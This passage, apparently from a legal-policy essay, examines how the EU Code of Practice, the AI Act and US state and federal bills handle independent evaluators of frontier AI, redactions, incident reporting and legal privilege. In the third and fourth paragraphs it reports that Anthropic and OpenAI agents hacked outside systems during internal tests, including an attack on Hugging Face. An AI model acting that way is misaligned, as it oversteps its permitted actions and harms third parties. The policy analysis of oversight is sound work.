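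The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is more specific about outside evaluators. It is voluntary, but Anthropic and OpenAI have signed it. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test the models with the most serious risks, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator after a proper search. Evaluation teams should get adequate time and access, which can include activations and gradients. They should also get relevant information such as training data and past test results, but the Code does not list deployment logs.

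After release, the signatories must give some evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the chains of thought of both. Signatories may not train their models on the evaluators' tests without permission, and they may not retaliate against the evaluators. The training restriction partly addresses the problem of developers learning the test questions, though developers may still keep the questions to assess risk. The Code has no rule for cases where an evaluator wants a lawyer's memo.

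The Commission may soon test these powers. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that their agents had hacked outside systems. By October, the Commission had reportedly asked them how they test and contain their models. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026), some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers this testing.

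The exemption in Article 2(8) covers research, testing and development that takes place before a developer puts a model on the market. Both companies were running internal tests when the incidents happened, so the lawyers have a serious argument. The argument is strongest for the internal model that played the leading part in the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not released it.

Under the same paragraph, the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". Claude did attack real companies, but the Act defines such testing as a trial deliberately run outside a laboratory or simulation, and an accident fits that definition poorly. The Commission may have a better argument if it investigates a model that is now on sale. Even if the Act did not regulate the earlier test, the transcripts are evidence of the finished model's risks, and Article 91 is not limited to documents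 written after the release.

### The American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they use outside evaluators. When they release a new model, they must also report how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing its catastrophic risks. But the law doesn't require an audit, so a developer can comply by reporting that it used no outside evaluators. The law also gives evaluators no right of access to model weights, logs or staff, and it doesn't settle whether a developer loses privilege over its lawyers' advice by showing it to an evaluator.

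SB 53 has a useful rule on redactions. A developer may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive information from documents the law requires it to publish, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reasons for removing it allow. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years. METR had to negotiate similar terms by contract. The duty to keep the text doesn't cover deployment logs, so a developer could keep the full report and delete the records behind it.

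New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days for most incidents. A short deadline gets the state an early account, but that account may not hold up. Anthropic's July explanation held up for only about six weeks. An independent auditor who could check the first account against the logs would help most with this problem, but New York's law does not provide for one.

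Illinois's SB 315 was signed in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

However, no state can fully solve the privilege problem. Suppose a developer shows its Illinois auditor a legal memo about a dangerous test result, and investors later sue the developer under federal securities law. Under Rule 501 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the federal court would apply federal privilege law, so a state's guarantee that the audit waives no privilege would not bind the court. Unless the memo was work product, the developer would have much the same reason as UBS to withhold it.

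### Federal proposals

Congress has not passed a law on auditing frontier AI. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three main proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

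The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. An evaluator who works there every day could notice things that a visitor with a fixed list of questions would miss, such as a test that engineers stopped running. The government would also have some power to respond to the evaluator's findings, whereas METR can only publish its findings, and only after the company has redacted them. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

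Government evaluators would make the privilege problem worse, because a developer that let an official read its lawyers' files could lose its privilege against shareholders, as Qwest did. The final text of any AI bill would need a clause like the 2006 statute for banks to prevent this. Otherwise, the developer's lawyers would have good reason to withhold their files from the evaluators. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so their lawyers would have more lawsuits to worry about.
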